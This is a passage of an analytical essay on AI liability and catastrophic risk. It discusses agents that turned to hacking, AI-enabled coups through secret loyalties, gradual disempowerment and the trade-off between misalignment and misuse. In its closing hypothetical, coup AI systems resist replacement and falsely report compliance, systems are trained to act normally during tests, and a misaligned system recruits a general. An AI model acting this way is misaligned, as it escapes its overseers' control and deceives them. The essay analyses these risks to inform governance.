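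Higgins thinks that to blame OpenAI he must deny that the agents acted on their own. He writes that AI cannot "take independent actions", and that the agents that entered Australian and American government systems were not rogue, because OpenAI had apparently not forbidden hacking. But he also quotes a New York Times report that the agents had been told to collect fairly mundane data and turned to hacking when they struggled. If nobody told them to hack, they chose that method themselves, at least in a minimal sense, which makes OpenAI's failure to restrict them worse.

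### Guns, hammers and agents

Salon also applies the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" to AI models and concludes that their creators are to blame. The slogan is an odd choice, because those who use it about guns want the law to punish the shooter and leave the product alone. Since 2005, a federal law has protected American gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. "People" in the original slogan means the users, so applying it consistently to AI would mean taking legal action against the operators of GTG-1002 without asking whether Anthropic should have built Claude differently.

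The slogan "Guns don't kill people, people do" suggests that changing the gun would not help because a person pulled the trigger. But the same angry man with a knife would probably kill fewer people. "The danger is people, not machines" has the same form and weakness. Most critics who say it want stricter regulation of AI companies, but a company could just as easily use it to argue against having its models tested.

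Ferguson's comparison with a tool is better, and for some purposes exactly right. Neither a hammer nor an agent can pay damages, and fining either would be silly. But a person directs each stroke of a hammer, whereas an agent is given an aim and chooses the steps. If a woman asks an agent to get her a table at a full restaurant, it might cancel a stranger's booking. She gave an instruction, but it would be misleading to say that the agent merely carried it out. A hammer also has few faults, and a buyer can check for a loose head. An agent is harder to check because its behaviour can change with the wording of a request, the setting, and what other agents write to it.

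The law already has rules that make one party answer for harm done by another that acts on its own. An employer usually has to pay when a delivery driver runs a red light on the job, even if the company handbook forbids it. In much of the common-law world, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay if it escapes and mauls somebody, however good the cage was. Both rules hold someone else liable while recognizing that the driver or the tiger did the harm.

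Neither rule fits agents perfectly. A driver has his own reason to be careful, because a victim can sue him too, but an agent has no such reason. The tiger rule is strict liability, so the keeper pays even if he did nothing wrong. That would be harsh on a small firm that sells a restaurant-booking agent, but more reasonable for a model that can break into other companies' systems. It would also close the gap that AB 316 leaves, because a developer could no longer escape liability by showing it had been careful.

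### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could justly be held responsible. We hold a machine's maker or operator responsible, he reasoned, because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways its maker could not have predicted even in principle. It would then be unfair to blame the maker or operator, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

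I think the gap is real but smaller than he suggests. Someone who can't predict what a machine will do usually knows that he can't, and can be blamed for releasing it anyway, like the man with the cable car. Strict liability would also make a careful developer pay for a harm that was nobody's fault, and the developer could insure against it. A moral gap would remain, since the victim would be compensated although nobody did anything wrong, but people already live with that after many accidents.

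When an automated system does harm, blame can fall too easily on the person closest to it, even if that person had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to turn off when Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road for hours while the car drove itself. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, since according to prosecutors she had been watching a television show. But Uber had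 designed a job in which a person with nothing to do for hours would predictably stop paying attention.

Ferguson's reliance on audit trails could produce more cases like hers. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and which limits they enforced. Such logs are useful, but they will often name a junior engineer who started the test and may omit the managers who set the deadline and those who restarted the tests after an alarm. So even when people are responsible for the harm, a court may hold the wrong ones liable.

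### When nobody is left to pay

Liability prevents harm mostly by making companies expect to pay for it. This works for small harms but gets weaker once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend only a twentieth of what the risk would justify.

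If the harm is severe enough, weighing the cost of lawsuits stops making sense, because there would be no courts and nobody to sue. Robodebt's victims got their money back because the Australian government was still there and could afford to pay. In the catastrophe that Carlsmith describes, a human court could not enforce a judgment even if there were survivors to bring a case. The company's owners would suffer along with everyone else, which ought to worry them more than any lawsuit. But it won't stop owners who think the risk is tiny, or who expect a rival to take it if they don't.

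The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed, as a partial remedy, that courts be able to add punitive damages when a minor accident reveals that a company had risked something far worse. A developer whose agents had created a one in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would owe another $100 million. This would make companies pay while they still can. But juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers.

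Requiring companies to buy insurance before release would help a little, but insurers can go bankrupt too, so the largest dangers need rules that apply before anyone is hurt. The White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs has told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately and fix them. Lieu and Moran's bill goes further and would let a government stop a model before there were any damages to claim. But an order to shut down a model works only while the company can obey it. OpenAI could still shut down its research model in July, but nobody could shut down a model whose weights strangers had already downloaded, or one that had copied itself to other people's computers.

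## Two scenarios in which obedient AI ends in catastrophe

A shutdown order doesn't help when an AI system does exactly what its controllers ask, because they have no reason to give one, even if what they ask for is a disaster for everyone else. In 2025 two groups of researchers published scenarios of this kind. In one, a few people use AI to seize control of a country. In the other, humanity loses its power without anyone seizing it.

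### A coup that needs no soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the first scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They start from the long-standing fact that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy parliament, officials to keep collecting taxes and police to arrest the opposition, and any of them may refuse.

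In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and 190 of them voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the next April, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The need for helpers also makes a plot hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who learns of it has a 1% chance of betraying it. A plot that needs twenty people stays secret about four times in five, but one that needs a thousand officers stays secret about one time in 23,000. The real difference is probably smaller, because officers don't decide independently and many wait to see what the others do. A commander who can replace officers and officials with AI doesn't need them to agree to the plot or keep it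 secret.

Davidson and his co-authors see three ways this could lead to a seizure of power. First, a head of state or a general who already has legal command could fill the army and the civil service with systems loyal only to him. A system is loyal in this sense if it puts one person's instructions above everyone else's, which takes only thin agency. Second, the leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems they sell, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup without any general having to join the plot. Third, a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking until they were strong enough to take over. Acemoglu's story about Corporation X leaves out the steps that this third route describes.

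The three researchers want AI companies to write and enforce rules against such uses, to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and to share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, to watch the leading AI projects more closely, and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company could hide a loyalty in the AI used across the whole army. Sharing a system with independent parties gives far fewer people access than publishing its weights would, so a parliament could have the same system as the president's office without a terrorist having it too.

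On the two-question test, a better president with the same robot army would not have turned it on parliament. The original president would also have failed with an army that refused unlawful orders, as some of Yoon's officers did. The machine is dangerous here because it does what its commander tells it to do. Defenders of the view that the danger is people can count this scenario as an example, but they would still need engineers to help prevent it.

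A democracy might hand its army to machines that obey one person without its generals, judges and legislators ever facing a clear choice, which they would see as dangerous and refuse. A government could replace one unit at a time, each for a good reason, under pressure from a rival doing the same. The machines could begin under a lawful chain of command, and a handful of people could change that later with a software update. The route through secret loyalties needs no public decision.

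Still, the objection is strong when applied to the present. No country has an army that could operate without people, and anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread over decades will think there is plenty of time to pass laws about who may command such an army. These laws will be easier to pass before anyone in office stands to lose by them.

The charge that people who fear misaligned machines ignore human power isn't true of all of them. Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, used to work at the UK AI Security Institute and at Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Carlsmith wrote his report. His other main subject is how quickly AI could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The version of the charge that Gebru and her co-authors made in 2023, two years before the Forethought report, is harder to answer. They objected to power that companies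 already had, and a report on future coups does little for the workers and artists they wanted to protect.

### Losing power when nobody takes it

In the second scenario, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated grab for power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that steady improvements in AI could cause this, even without a sudden jump in ability. They use "alignment" broadly, to mean how well any system, including an economy or a government, gives people what they want.

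In their account, people keep these large systems roughly aligned in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because an economy or a government that depends on people's work has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think the second way is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

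**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A customer who buys a coffee usually has the money because somebody needs her work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the money no longer goes to her. Each firm has a reason to switch, since its competitors will, and since AI can work all night, costs little to copy and has no minimum wage. People who expect a machine to take over a trade also stop learning it, which leaves employers even more dependent on machines. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before the last tasks are automated, so automation would initially appear to benefit workers.

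**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to each other could keep such an ideology going without believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out much the same character in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

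**The state.** Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced to. States that live on oil money need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with AI would be in a similar position. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

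Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct the others would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

An invented town shows how this could happen without anyone intending harm. Its council spends £10 million a year, £8 million of which comes from residents. To compete with a rival that has cut its prices, a haulage firm hands its scheduling and then its driving to AI. Other firms do the same, and a data centre opens to serve them. Fifteen years later residents pay £2 million, while the data centre and the automated firms pay £8 million. In a dry summer the residents ask the council to limit the data centre's use of water. If the residents moved away, the council would now lose only a fifth of its income, when it would once have lost most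 of it. The council's AI adviser reports, correctly, that a limit would put the budget at risk, and the councillors vote against it. Residents can elect new councillors, who will face the same budget. The owner of the haulage firm wanted to stay in business, the councillors wanted to keep the schools open, and the AI systems did what they were asked to do.

At this stage the residents have lost influence but may live comfortably, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and water until people struggle to meet basic needs, even as the economy grows fast. Kulveit and colleagues compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed by a system they neither understand nor influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be permanent and could end in extinction.

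### Why neither account fits the slow version

Carlsmith's fifth claim describes the same result, in which nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. But his fourth claim, that AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended, is not part of the town's story. Kulveit and colleagues say the drift can continue while each system successfully pursues the goal somebody gave it. Solving misalignment would therefore not prevent the drift.

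The people account fits only a little better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies risks by features such as intent and the number of agents involved. It lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and as caused by many agents together rather than any single one, which makes it a structural risk. The haulage firm's owner could have refused to automate, but more care would have bankrupted him and changed nothing else. A different AI system would hardly have helped either, because it would have been about as cheap. An agreement among many firms and governments might have worked, but it is odd to call the lack of such an agreement a failure of care.

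People made every decision in the town, so someone could still hold them responsible, but that doesn't help anyone work out whom to stop. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They suggest starting with measurements such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. They also want limits on AI's influence and stronger human control over institutions.

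The main objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for treating society as a passive onlooker. Every feedback loop in them speeds the decline, although people have often organised to resist new machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong job protections and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the country's economy, so each may take a different path from the United States.

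The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that a slow danger leaves time to respond. By the time a coup or an AI takeover is obvious, it may be too late to stop, but people could study gradual disempowerment as it unfolded, with powerful AI to help them. The post also argues that handing a decision to AI is not always a loss. Aligned AI might decide many questions better than people do, and refusing its help could be a serious mistake.

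Kulveit and colleagues anticipate much of this. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, and that a state with AI surveillance could break up protests before they grew. The deeper problem is that most successful resistance works by withholding something the other side needs. Studios had to bargain with the screenwriters in 2023 because they still needed scripts from them. The textile workers had less to withhold, and Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

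So the objection is strongest for the years when employers and governments still need people, and it makes a permanent, worldwide loss of power look less certain than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But Jedlička thinks the resistance could harden into conflict between a bloc that lives off AI and a bloc that AI has impoverished. Such a conflict would give the president in the coup scenario a good pretext for sending in his machines.

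### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Both scenarios could happen even if researchers solved alignment in the narrow sense of making an AI system try to do whatever its designers or users want. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that this could itself lead to catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) quotes his view that completely aligned AGI tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is". Anyone with a monopoly on such a system might have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". He therefore proposed that liberal democracies aim for "symbiosis" with AGI instead of alignment.

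Friederich argues that if AGI is powerful enough to dominate humanity in pursuit of its own aims, it is also powerful enough to do so for its owner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the result a candidate dilemma, in which misaligned AGI could lead to a takeover by the system and aligned AGI could lead to a takeover by whoever controls it.

They don't think the dilemma follows from the meaning of "aligned", because it depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system that gave weight to the interests of every being that morality protects would have nobody left to oppress. The dilemma also depends on whether the system keeps following a person's or group's aims as they change. Suppose engineers train a king's system in January, when he wants peace, and by June he wants to invade his neighbour. A system that still pursues his January aims won't help with the invasion, but one that follows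 his aims as they change will. The first is safer if the king's aims get worse, but it will also keep pursuing the January aims if they turn out to be foolish, and then it has become misaligned.

They argue that, in practice, some of the leading techniques for making AI safer also make it easier to misuse. One group of techniques trains models on feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its scores are used to train the first model. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI model gives the feedback. Developers use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everybody, including a poisoner, so protection against misuse depends on harmlessness, which a small, cheap round of further training can remove.

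The other technique they discuss is representation engineering, in which researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model associated with a trait such as honesty or power-seeking, and strengthen or weaken it directly. An engineer could therefore use the method to make a model more power-seeking. How dangerous each method is depends largely on who has access to the model.

| Way to redirect a model | Access it takes | Who has that access |
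|---|---|---|
| Prompts written to get round its training | Ordinary use | Any customer |
| More training on new feedback | A service that lets customers retrain the model, or the weights | Designers and some customers |
| Representation engineering | A view of the model's internal activity | Designers, thieves who steal the weights, or everyone if the weights are public |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's most general argument is that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody could rely on the system to carry out a long plan. This is true, but it proves less than it seems to. Steering makes a car more useful to a getaway driver, yet nobody would sell cars without it. Developers will likewise make their systems follow instructions, because customers won't pay for ones that don't. They still have to choose which instructions a system should refuse, and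 from whom.

The two philosophers themselves say that the trade-off does not show alignment research to be a mistake. Suppose that without the research there is a 20% chance of a catastrophic takeover by AI and a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.80 × 0.99), or 20.8%. Now suppose the research lowers the chance of takeover to 5% and raises the chance of misuse to 8%. The total falls to 1 − (0.95 × 0.92), or 12.6%, so the research was worth doing. If it had raised the chance of misuse to 20%, the total would have risen to 24%. With these invented figures, the research reduces the total risk as long as the chance of misuse stays below about 17%.

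Some measures might lower both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see promise in research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar conditions or hostile prompts. A robust version of Claude might have kept refusing GTG-1002 whatever story the operators told it. They also favour control methods, which are meant to stop a system from doing damage even if it is working against its overseers.

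They put the most weight on governance, because a rule that reduces one of the dangers rarely increases the other. Slowing a race between companies or states gives everyone more time for safety work. Outside assessments before release, clear liability and checks on who is using a system should help against both criminals and misaligned systems. Publishing weights is an exception, because they consider its overall effect uncertain.

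A harder question is whether a system should let people change its goals. If it does, its engineers can repair it, but a thief or dictator can repurpose it by the same means. A system that protects its goals will resist thieves and dictators, but also engineers trying to fix a mistake in those goals. Nobody yet knows how to build a system that can tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest studying whether a limited tendency to keep its goals could make a system harder to misuse without making an AI takeover much more likely.

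### A ruler who cannot check his own army

The two dangers in this trade-off, AI that disobeys and people who misuse AI that obeys, could both arise from a single plot. In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report, under the title *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anybody who attempts a coup with AI probably also makes it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and can't easily have people control it at the same time.

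Suppose a president wants to rule for life. He replaces the 40,000 officers of his interior ministry with AI systems that his engineers have trained to put his instructions above the law. Government inspectors test such systems, so the engineers also train them to behave normally during tests. Then he dismisses most of the engineers, since any of them might talk. If the systems have a defect that the engineers missed, the tests won't reveal it to him either, and most of the people who might have noticed it are gone.

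In a hypothetical case with a 10% chance of a dangerous defect and a full staff that would catch nine defects in ten, the risk is 1% with the staff in place and 10% without them. His plot has made a machine takeover ten times as likely without changing the machines.

The coup succeeds. A year later the president decides to replace the systems with a newer model. Their overriding instruction is to protect his rule from every threat, and they treat the changeover as a threat because it would leave the palace unguarded for several days. They postpone it. When he insists, they falsely report that they have complied. Before the coup he could have sent soldiers to cut the power, but now he has none. The systems kept themselves running because they could not protect him otherwise, not because they aimed to govern the country. Instrumental convergence rests on the same reasoning.

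The commenter on LessWrong points out that if the systems had handed over power and kept obeying the president, that would have been good evidence that his engineers had aligned them. But he could get that evidence only by risking the country.

The system could also approach a person first. A misaligned system with access to government email might find a general with a grudge and offer him a plan, a forecast of which units would hesitate, and money from accounts it controlled. The general would believe he was using the system, and if he already wanted power, he would need little persuading. This version is speculative, and in the Hugging Face breach, an agent considered writing to a researcher but dropped the idea.

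The critics' Argument from Human Frailty fits the general better than it fits AI risk as a whole, because the system depends on his ambition and a country with fewer such generals would be safer. But that doesn't mean the system can be left alone, since it can keep looking until it finds someone who will accept.

The safeguards against these combined plots are much the same whoever starts them. An auditor can search a system for hidden loyalties without knowing whether it secretly serves the president, the company that built it, or an aim that nobody gave it. A second supplier, or a unit of human soldiers with its own access to the power switch, would help in all three cases. A president who means to stay in office for life will try to remove these safeguards first, so other people need the legal power to keep them in place.
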